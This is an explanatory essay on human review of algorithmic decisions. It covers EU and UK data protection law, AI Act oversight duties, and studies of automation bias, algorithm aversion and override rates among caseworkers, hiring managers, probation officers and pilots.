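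The break-even rule doesn't apply to a goal that the model leaves out. If the law forbids suspending a payment while a child is in hospital, the suspension is unlawful even if the 60% estimate is accurate, so there is no point in counting how many such families turn out to have an overpayment. Recht also objects that doctors and trial judges often consider benefits that actuarial evaluations don't capture. This objection is persuasive where the law requires an official to consider those benefits, but much less so where the goal is the official's own. A caseworker who thinks pensioners deserve leniency is also pursuing a goal the model leaves out, and claimants can hardly challenge a policy that only she knows about.

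Suspected discrimination combines claims of both kinds. The caseworker may mean that the advice is wrong more often for people with foreign names. Suppose the program recommends suspending 100 of them and is wrong about 35, compared with 10 in every 100 for everyone else. This is a serious inequality, but if both kinds of error are equally bad, the break-even rule wouldn't justify overriding all 100, because she would correct 35 decisions and spoil 65. If a wrongly stopped payment is four times as bad as a missed overpayment, the threshold is 20% and the rule does justify the overrides.

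She may instead mean that the program uses a person's origin, or a proxy such as a postcode, in a way the law forbids. That would be wrong even if it made the scores more accurate. In either case, she can learn very little from a single file, because the evidence is a pattern across many files. Her most useful response is probably to report that pattern.

### The case for treating files alike

All these grounds let an outcome depend partly on who handles the file. A formula gives two claimants with identical data the same answer, which has some value apart from accuracy. The claimants can compare their treatment, and neither gains from being assigned a kinder caseworker. Burgess supported his parole scoring partly for such reasons. According to Recht, he thought it could be less political and fairer than the existing system, and he wanted parole to become more liberal.

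Private information creates a less obvious inequality, because claimants who speak the language well and can ring during office hours are more likely to give the caseworker a reason to override. If 300 claimants have received arrears and 100 of them ring, the other 200 may lose their payments even though the same facts apply to them. Discretion would then reduce the number of mistakes, but the benefit would go to the people most able to ask.

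On the other hand, people with identical files can still differ. A program that misreads every payment of arrears treats those 300 claimants equally badly, and the 100 who rang would gain nothing if the caseworker ignored them for the sake of consistency.

An office can avoid much of this conflict by looking for overrides that recur. Once several caseworkers have recorded arrears as their reason, the office could send a question about arrears to every claimant the program flags for extra income, including those who would never have phoned. The reason then becomes part of the rule and applies to everyone. This won't work for true broken legs, which are too rare and varied to list in advance. For those, an office has to rely on someone's judgement, so it matters a good deal how often people are right when they think they have found one.

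### Managers who overrode a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, tested this in 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service work. The economists couldn't name the job but compared it to data entry or call centre work. The firms had introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red for high, moderate or low potential. They encouraged recruiting managers to use the ratings but let them hire whom they preferred. The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed, because the firms paid for several weeks of training and the median worker left after 99 days.

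The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. Those hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer.

The researchers then looked at what happened when managers departed from the ratings. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while leaving a green one unhired, or a red applicant while leaving a yellow or green one unhired. They then divided each manager's total by the largest number that manager could have made. The average rate was 22% across about 400,000 applicants and 445 managers.

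They reasoned that if managers depart from the test only when they have good private information, those who do so more often should hire better workers. If managers also make exceptions out of favouritism or misplaced confidence, frequent exceptions should go with worse hires. They found that among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time. Locations that made more exceptions also gained less from introducing the test. It lengthened stays by about a quarter at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at a location one standard deviation above that.

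A further comparison gave more direct evidence on whether particular exceptions were right. Some applicants whom a manager passed over in one month got a job there later. Among them, greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows whom the manager had hired ahead of them, though this estimate is imprecise. The differences were clearer when the manager had hired a red. Passed-over greens stayed roughly 14% longer than the red, and passed-over yellows 12% longer.

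The researchers had figures on output per hour for about a quarter of the hires, and found no sign that managers who made more exceptions got more productive workers. These estimates were noisy, but they make it hard to defend the exceptions as a sensible choice of people who would leave sooner but work harder.

The biggest weakness of the study is that the researchers saw who was hired but not who received an offer. If every green applicant turned a job down and the manager then hired a yellow, the hire would count as an exception even though she hadn't chosen to make one. The result held when they looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this is less likely but still possible. Nobody assigned discretion to managers at random either, so those who made many exceptions could have faced worse applicants in ways the data don't show.

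Hoffman and colleagues also caution that the finding may not hold in other settings. The workers did one simple task on their own, and the recruiters generally didn't supervise them afterwards, so the recruiters had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Private information may be worth more in skilled jobs. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers of scientific proposals had useful knowledge that CVs and other measures lacked.

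The result also doesn't show that every exception was bad. A manager who spots one real broken leg and imagines four would produce the same pattern as a manager who is always slightly wrong. A firm might do better to cap the number of exceptions, or to tell managers how their earlier exceptions turned out, than to ban exceptions altogether. The researchers warn that restricting discretion could demoralise managers and would hurt the decisions of those who have valuable information.

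### Probation officers who had to give reasons

The hiring managers apparently didn't have to justify their overrides, and requiring written reasons might prevent overrides based on exceptions that aren't real. American federal probation officers must give written reasons. They use a tool that scores 15 risk factors and assigns each person under supervision to one of four levels. An officer who departs from the tool at her own discretion must give a comprehensive justification, and a supervisor must approve every override.

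Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, studied 259,571 people whom officers assessed between 2012 and 2017. Officers overrode the tool's risk level in 10.6% of cases, nearly always to raise it, and the adjusted levels predicted new arrests less well than the original ones. Within two years, 15.0% of people with an override were arrested again, compared with 18.9% of the whole group.

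Most other studies of risk tools for offenders had similar results. *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI*, by Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues, reports that youth justice staff in Québec overrode their tool in 32.5% of 597 cases, again usually to raise the risk level. But excessive caution can't be the whole explanation. Cohen and colleagues describe a Canadian study of 3,646 adults in which most of the 237 overrides lowered the risk level, and predictions for those people also got worse. In a study of young offenders in Ohio, however, the loss of accuracy was small enough to be due to chance.

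The federal figures don't show that written reasons are useless, since there was no comparison group of officers who could override without them. About 45% of the overrides were made under a policy on people convicted of sex offences, and not because an officer had noticed something unusual about the case. Only 13.6% of that group were arrested again, but closer supervision may have prevented some offences. The arrests counted could also be for any felony or misdemeanour. If an officer raised someone's level because another sex offence would be so grave, and not because she thought an arrest likely, we can't judge her decision by the number of arrests.

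## European Union and United Kingdom law on when human review counts

The hiring managers and probation officers overrode their tools fairly often, and on average this made their decisions worse. European data protection law addresses the opposite concern, that the person who signs a decision always follows the computer's advice. If the signer's part in the decision is too small to count, the law treats the decision as automated and gives the person affected extra rights.

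### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from judging someone's behaviour on automated processing alone. An EU directive extended the rule to other decisions in 1995.

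Refusing someone a benefit has a legal effect, and the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as another decision the article covers. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. They can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to Rijo, the EU's Court of Justice held in February 2025 that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, and can't refuse simply by citing trade secrets.

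These rights apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. As under Convention 108+, the claimant loses them if a caseworker glances at the case and clicks "suspend", and her click counts as human involvement. He may still be able to appeal under benefits law. But a token review can leave him with weaker data protection rights than no review, which gives the office an incentive to add one.

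The largest recent case is partly a dispute over whether a human took part in the decisions. On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over driver accounts it deactivated between 2018 and 2022. Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the authority found computers had permanently removed some drivers with low customer ratings. Uber replied that it had never automated permanent removals, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. It plans to appeal.

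In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to turn the right into a list of permitted cases and to let an organisation rely on the contract exception even where a person could have taken the decision. The change doesn't appear to have become law, because Rijo still described the original article as the rule in October 2026. The draft would make automated decisions easier to justify, but it kept the word "solely", so it would not change how much a human must do for a decision to fall outside the article.

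### When the score is itself the decision

The Court of Justice came close to that question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she thought were wrong. It disclosed her score and a rough outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

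The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision. The Court held that it is if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The CJEU reasoned that "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation. The processing was solely automated because a computer had produced the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low, so the score significantly affected applicants. The bank's actions mattered only to this last condition. The Court never considered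 how carefully a loan officer read the application, because it treated the score itself as the decision, and the score was produced before any loan officer saw the application.

The Court chose this reading because the alternative left applicants with nobody to ask about the score. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but could say that it hadn't made the decision, and the bank that made it generally didn't know how the score worked. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if no applicant complains. This helps the many people who never learn that a score led to their refusal.

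The SCHUFA judgment suggests that a score still counts as a decision when an official is free to depart from it but never does, since the Court relied on what banks did in practice and not on what their rules allowed. For example, the score would count as a decision if a bank's handbook let staff lend to anyone but they refused nearly everyone with a low score.

It is less clear how far this extends to a benefits office that runs its own program. The Court tied its worry about a gap in protection to cases with three parties, and an office that both calculates the score and makes the decision can't claim ignorance of either. But the Court's phrase for the score's influence, a "determining role", fits an in-house score equally well. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, read the judgment broadly. They think a decision can count as automated if it rests decisively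 on an earlier automated one, even when the person responsible has real power to decide otherwise. The law may well be heading that way, but the Court didn't need to go that far to decide the SCHUFA case.

As a test of human review, the judgment also fails to distinguish deference to a score from agreement with it. If a score is very accurate, even careful loan officers who read every file will refuse nearly everyone with a low score.

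### What regulators ask of a reviewer

In guidelines of 2017, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The review must be more than a token gesture. If someone routinely applies the computer's output to people and has no actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, repeated these points in 2019 and added that reviewers should weigh up and interpret a recommendation.

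A separate standard applies to the review a person can demand after an automated decision. The ICO quotes European guidance under which this reviewer, too, needs the authority and capability to change the result. If a bank automates every refusal and offers a good review to applicants who complain, it has provided a safeguard, but the refusals are still automated and the rules on automated decisions still apply to them.

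Authority is the easiest part of the test to check from documents, because a job description or a software permission will show it. Competence and the use of all relevant data are harder to check. The European test has no explicit time requirement, but a caseworker with four minutes per file probably couldn't consider all the relevant data.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act also added this test to the rules for the police,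 in section 50A of the Data Protection Act 2018.

The Act also changed what happens when a decision fails the test. An EU organisation needs one of the three exceptions, but a UK organisation may generally go ahead if it tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, get a human to intervene, and contest it. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity data. The change reduces protection, but it also weakens the incentive to hire someone just to approve the algorithm's output, because a UK lender can openly automate its decisions and offer the safeguards.

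The draft guidance in ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) ("ADM" is automated decision-making) gives the most detailed test so far. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when doing so can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
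- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should check every decision. Spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count as human involvement either, because the designers finished their work before anyone applied. The ICO also wants organisations to record how the reviewer took part.

In its example of a decision that passes, an employee keeps arriving late, the clocking-in system flags him, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. This is an easy case because the manager can check whether the employee was late. A caseworker can't look up whether a claim really has a 60% chance of containing an overpayment, which is presumably why the Act singles out profiling.

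The ICO found harder cases in recruitment. *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its report on hiring tools, describes employers who mostly believed that their software only supported decisions, because managers saw the scores and picked the candidates. In one case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score, but in practice reads the green candidates' answers and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that these rejections are solely automated.

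The same manager can be meaningfully involved in the decisions about some candidates while the decisions about others count as automated. This seems right, since a rejected candidate gains nothing from the attention the manager gave to somebody else. An employer therefore can't defend its process by showing the average time managers spend on an application.

This guidance isn't final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the regulator had indicated it would publish a final version that summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. But the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on advertising published on 13 November, still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, isn't expected to take effect before 2027.

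### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The test in data protection law is whether a human took part in a particular decision. The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the equipment and working conditions of the person who oversees a system. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits.

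Article 14(4) requires the provider to supply a high-risk system in a way that lets the people who oversee it understand what it can and can't do, watch for faults, "remain aware" of their possible automation bias, and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to stop the system, and to decide in any particular situation not to use it or to disregard, override or reverse its output. All of these requirements apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

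Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't make an override depend on "reasonable arguments", as the Council of Europe's 2017 guidelines do. But Article 14 regulates products. It requires the provider to build a system whose output a caseworker can reject, but it doesn't stop her manager from punishing her for rejecting it. Article 26(2) applies to the deployer, here her employer, which must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep any logs they control for at least six months.

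None of this requires anyone to review a particular decision about a loan or a benefit. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14(5) of the Act generally bars a deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The legislature evidently chose not to require such a check for most systems.

The duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

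### A clerk who follows 99 scores in 100

Suppose a bank buys credit scores from an agency, and its software turns each score into a recommendation to accept or refuse. A clerk handles 100 applications, of which the software recommends accepting 75 and refusing 25. She follows 99 of the recommendations. In the remaining case, the software recommends refusing an applicant over an unpaid debt, but she sees proof in his file that he has paid it and approves the loan. She refuses the other 24 applicants with low scores.

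A clerk who reads every file for ten minutes could have produced this record. So could one who reads the applications that the software recommends accepting, glances at the rest, and happened to notice the proof of payment because it was on top.

| Test | Reads every file | Glances at the refusals |
|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA, applied to the agency's score | Probably an automated decision | Probably an automated decision |
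| GDPR Article 22, applied to the bank's refusals | Probably not solely automated | Solely automated |
| UK Article 22A | Meaningful involvement | None for most refused applicants |
| AI Act Article 14, for the provider | Met if she can understand and override the output and stay aware of automation bias | The same |
| AI Act Article 26(2), for the bank | Probably met | Doubtful if the bank gave her too little time |

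The SCHUFA test gives the same answer for both because it depends on how often a low score leads to a refusal. Here that happens in 24 cases out of 25, which seems close enough to "almost all". The agency would therefore need an exception under Article 22, however conscientious the bank's clerk is. UK courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but don't have to follow it, because the Court gave it after the UK had left the EU.

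The next two rows depend on facts that the override rate can't show. The careful clerk's review counts if she also has the authority and training that regulators expect. Under Laux and Ruschemeier's broad reading, even her refusals could be automated decisions, though that would be strange if she had read the files and would have refused the same people without a score. The other clerk's one override shows that she has authority, but it doesn't make her review count for the 24 people whose files she barely opened.

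The bank's refusals can still be lawful if the clerk fails these tests. In the EU, the bank could try to rely on the contract exception or on consent. In the UK, it could treat the refusals as automated and offer the safeguards. In both places, the bank's main mistake would be telling applicants that a person had considered their case.

In the last two rows, the AI Act may not cover the score at all. Laux and Ruschemeier think SCHUFA's own scoring is unlikely to meet the Act's definition of an AI system. The same could be true of the ordinary statistical models that many benefits offices use.

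An inspector could learn little about which clerk she was dealing with by counting overrides in 100 files. Suppose careful reading would lead a clerk to override 3% of recommendations. A careful clerk would still have about a 19% chance of making at most one override in 100 files. If the rate were 5%, the chance would be about 4%. At either rate, a careful clerk would be very unlikely to make as few as ten overrides in 1,000 files. But the inspector doesn't know the rate for a careful clerk. She could estimate it by asking experienced staff to reread a sample of the files, and could check the software's logs to see how long the clerk had each refusal open.

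### Awareness duties and the causes of bias

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the AI Act gives the duty on automation bias to the wrong party, or at least to only one of the right ones. The Act requires the provider to make it possible for the clerk to stay aware of the bias. But research attributes the bias to more than screen design, including workload, task difficulty, tiredness, training, and whether people have to answer for the outcome. The bank controls most of these. For example, the provider can show the clerk a warning about relying too much on the score, but it can't extend the twenty seconds she has for each file.

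Awareness is also a narrow goal. A training video might make the clerk aware of her bias without reducing it, whereas halving her workload would probably reduce it even if she were no more aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect some providers to treat the duty as met once they put a notice in the manual. They argue that Article 14 should require measures that make the bias less likely. They also think Articles 14 and 26(2) can plausibly be read together to require deployers, as well as providers, to make overseers aware of the bias, as far as deployers control its causes. That reading alone wouldn't oblige a bank to reduce the clerk's workload.

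Enforcement would be difficult even then. One bad decision doesn't prove a tendency, and rerunning a bank's whole review process as an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the working conditions and the time stamps on decisions.

To find that an overseer showed automation bias, a court would also need to know what the right decision was. In one example, a hiring tool's provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The tool picks four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the target. An overseer might still think the selection fair, and EU discrimination law relies less on such ratios than on context. Without agreement that the output was wrong, nobody can show that the overseer was biased in accepting it.

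Their claims are in some tension. They say that providers don't control the main causes of the bias, but also that a provider hasn't met its duty unless overseers are actually aware of the bias, and that bias could be evidence of the provider's failure. A provider could then be fined because a bank set a quota of 180 files an hour. The argument works better if authorities hold each party responsible only for what it controls, which is the screen in the provider's case and the quota in the bank's.

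Laux and Ruschemeier also notice a gap in the Act's definition of high risk. Providers can decide for themselves that some systems are exempt, such as one that only checks a completed human assessment and isn't meant to influence it without proper review. Automation bias could still lead people to change their assessments. The worry is sound, but the exemption never covers systems that profile people, so it should be of little use to companies selling credit or benefit scores.

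Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, not only on automation bias. If designers concentrate on that one bias, they may encourage clerks to distrust good advice and wrongly refuse applicants. Standards are easier to change than legislation. But the research is still unsettled, as Laux and Ruschemeier admit, so a bank might not learn much from a standard that refers to it.

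### Green's case against relying on reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, surveyed 41 policies and found three approaches. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. All three depend on people being able to spot and correct a program's mistakes. Green argues that the evidence mostly shows they can't. People defer to bad advice, override good advice, and often do no better with an explanation of how the program works.

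He concludes that such policies do harm by making flawed tools look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of an inaccurate or unfair program by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the official takes the blame instead of the managers who bought the program or the company that sold it.

The first part of this argument is an empirical claim, and the experiments and field studies in the following sections give it mixed support. The second part, that oversight rules legitimise bad tools, is harder to test because it requires knowing how many agencies would have dropped a tool if they couldn't have promised that a human would check it. Still, Article 22 clearly illustrates the mechanism, because the bank doesn't have to follow the rules on automated decisions if a clerk's involvement counts.

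According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the European Parliament noted in an opinion that keeping a human in the loop isn't a feasible correction in every case, and mentioned experiments on the subject. The Act's final text left out that explanation but kept the duty of oversight.

Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency that wants to use a program would first have to justify using any program for that kind of decision. If it planned to rely on staff to catch errors, it would have to produce evidence that they can. The public, or a body accountable to it, would then review the justification and could refuse permission. This puts the burden on the agency before anyone is harmed, instead of on a busy caseworker. It would also take time, and agencies might become skilled at writing justifications. Green wrote about government, so his proposal would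 need some changes to cover the lender's clerk.

Other scholars accept much of this evidence but still see a use for reviewers. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price point out that a reviewer may do more than correct errors. She may also give reasons, treat the applicant with respect, or be someone the law can hold responsible. They want lawmakers to specify which of these roles they intend and then design the whole system around it. This is a good reply to the claim that an inaccurate reviewer is always useless, but it doesn't justify review by the clerk who only glances at refusals, since she does none of these things either.

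Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) set out four conditions under which oversight can work in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. The overseer needs the power to change what happens, access to the relevant information, control over her own attention and behaviour, and intentions that suit the job. These conditions are more demanding than the regulators' tests, which cover authority and data but nothing like attention. For example, a clerk with every permission would fail the third condition if she were too tired to concentrate.

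Laux and Ruschemeier also suggest, in the Act's defence, that it may reflect a choice to tolerate some human error so that people rather than machines keep the power to decide. A legislature can reasonably make this choice, but it should know how many errors it is accepting. Those errors harm applicants, who have not been asked whether they accept them.

These positions are closer in practice than they sound, because most of them lead to testing the reviewers along with the program. A benefits office could investigate a random sample of claims to find the right answer for each, then have caseworkers decide the same claims with the program's advice and under their usual time limits. The caseworkers would make the decisions more accurate only if more than half of the recommendations they overrode were wrong. Otherwise, the office would need another reason to involve them.

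## Controlled experiments on when people follow automated advice

Psychologists have been testing how people use automated advice since the 1990s, starting with pilots. The aviation industry had automated cockpits largely to reduce human error, but some researchers suspected that the computers were also causing new kinds of error. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) found that people with an imperfect automated aid made both omission and commission errors.

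Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation* (1998), describes an experiment in which eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button when they passed a point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but said that the gauges and the map were always right.

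The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on the other six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the correct information was on the same screen.

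Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reported these error rates and said they should cause alarm about cockpit design. It did not mention that the students with the aid did better overall.

| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid announced nothing | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
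| **All events** | **100** | **88.7** | **83.7** |

The "about 6" is the total minus the other figures. With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it got right and about six fewer on the events it got wrong. If students kept behaving the same way, the aid would improve their total as long as it failed on fewer than about 20% of events. But the total counts every event equally, and a pilot would presumably accept several missed map points to avoid one mistake with an engine.

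Aviation Today describes an experiment in which trained pilots flew a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, and the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of a fire were available. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, then wrote on a questionnaire that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

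The students and pilots in the cockpit could check the advice against instruments, and the students knew that theirs were never wrong. Our caseworker in the benefits office has a file that may be incomplete and a claimant who may be lying. She would probably find wrong advice harder to detect, but she also has more excuse for following it.

### Accountability and training

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether holding students responsible for their decisions made them more careful in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Students who had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance made fewer errors than those who didn't.

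Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this only when they looked through the data afterwards. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments. If so, a manager can't make staff equally careful by telling them they will have to answer for mistakes.

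The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing indicators that had not been there. This is a problem for any office that relies on written reasons, because a caseworker could honestly record that she had checked the claimant's bank statements when she had only expected them to agree with the score.

In a second experiment in the NASA report, 144 students flew either alone or in pairs. On average they followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions and missed 1.85 of six unannounced events. These results did not change significantly when students flew in pairs, when the word "Verify" was added to every instruction, or when students were told beforehand that they must verify instructions.

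Training about the two kinds of error worked better. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, about a third fewer than the 3.84 followed by students given ordinary training. So the AI Act's duty to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias may do some good. But the trained students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions minutes after the experimenters had warned them about this, and the training didn't reduce missed events.

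The result for pairs also doesn't show that the Act's rule on two separate confirmations for biometric matches is useless, because the students in each pair worked together. They sat side by side, and one pressed all the buttons while the other did multiplication problems and helped watch the screen. Two people who decide without seeing each other's decisions might catch more errors.

### Why people stop checking

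Parasuraman and Manzey, in the review cited earlier, attribute automation bias largely to attention. People with several tasks look less often at whatever an automated system is also monitoring. This fits the flight simulator experiment, where the joystick needed constant attention. However, students with the aid kept the target centred no better than students without it, and found the session just as difficult. If the aid freed some of their attention, they don't seem to have used it on the joystick.

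Trust is probably another cause, but not the whole explanation. The students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they guessed that only about 82% of its instructions were right. The actual figure was 94%. The correlations in Skitka's report suggest that students made fewer errors if they thought the aid erred more often, although she seems to say the opposite at one point.

Skitka also suggests that people do less because they treat the machine as a colleague who shares the work. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors, with a correlation of 0.66 for commission errors. The experimenters asked them only at the end, so some may have been rationalizing their mistakes. Skitka's other suggestion is that people see the computer as an authority and obey it.

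Not checking can also be a reasonable choice. Let e be the probability that the advice is wrong, d the probability that a check would reveal this, L the value of avoiding the mistake, and c the effort of checking. A check is worth making when

e × d × L > c.

Suppose a check catches half of the program's mistakes, and avoiding a mistake is worth 20 times the effort of a check. The caseworker should then check whenever the advice is more than 10% likely to be wrong. If the office improves the program so that its error rate falls from 15% to 5%, she should stop checking. But she bears the effort of checking, while the claimant bears most of the harm from a mistake. If she counts only the harm to herself, she will stop checking while the error rate is still well above 10%.

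This is one reason people can find a reliable aid's errors harder to catch. Another is that they get less practice. A caseworker who sees an error in every ten files soon learns what errors look like, but with one in every thousand she may go months without seeing any. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera that found more automation bias with consistently very accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied between high and low.

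A better aid usually still means fewer mistakes in total, but offices should watch for small improvements that lead staff to check less carefully, because these can increase the total. Suppose a program makes 60 errors in 1,000 files and staff catch 60% of them, so 24 get through. If the office improves the program until it makes only 10 errors, at most 10 can get through, even if staff stop checking altogether. But if the program still makes 40 errors and staff now catch only 30% of them, 28 get through and claimants are worse off than before.

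### People who abandon an algorithm

Other experiments seem to show the reverse. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do, based on their applications. Participants could tie their pay either to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's, usually their own. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person. They apparently forgave people's mistakes more easily than the model's.

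In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers let some participants adjust a model's forecasts of school pupils' test results on a 100-point scale. These participants were much more likely to choose to use the model, and whether they could change a forecast by ten points or only two made little difference. They also earned more money, because the model forecast better than they did and they couldn't change its forecasts much.

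This is an argument for discretion that the break-even rule leaves out. If staff ignore a tool they can't alter, an office may get more accurate decisions by letting them alter it a little, even if most of their changes are bad. How to apply this to benefits is less clear, because a recommendation to suspend payment can't be moved by two points. The office could let caseworkers adjust the score by up to five points. With a cut-off of 50%, this could change the decision only for claimants with scores between 45% and 55%. The decision for our claimant with 60% would stay the same, whatever he said on the phone.

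The two groups of experiments can be reconciled because they put people in different situations. Skitka's students were busy, and following the aid saved them the effort of watching the gauges. Dietvorst's participants had time to think and were choosing whether to use a model at all. A person can prefer not to give a job to a machine and still follow its instructions most of the time once they appear on her screen.

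Whether people follow an algorithm also depends on their experience with it, particularly which of its mistakes they see. Dietvorst's participants saw the model's errors next to the correct answers. In a benefits office, complaints will mostly come from claimants whose payments were wrongly stopped. A caseworker might therefore become suspicious of the program's recommendations to suspend payments, which is algorithm aversion, while never learning to doubt its recommendations to pay, which is automation bias.

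We can learn little about blame from either group of experiments, because participants could lose a little money or feel foolish, but nobody could sue or discipline them. The later section on bail judges covers liability as a motive for following a score. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists, despite their professional expertise, give AI predictions too little weight.

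### Cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues looked for both errors in the same people. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, from nine countries. Each participant made ten identifications with seven or ten seconds to look. In most rounds they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

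In the easier rounds with AI advice, members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets did so in 3.9%. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right and this mistake was impossible. In trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for cadets, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answer in 8.5% of trials when told the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested. Members of the public changed theirs in 11.7% and 11.4% of trials, respectively.

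Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but the groups differed in other ways. The cadets took the survey in 2025 and the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Cadets also got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing lose little by taking advice. The difference between the groups remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but the model can't separate the effect of training from the effect of traits that people who go to West Point already had.

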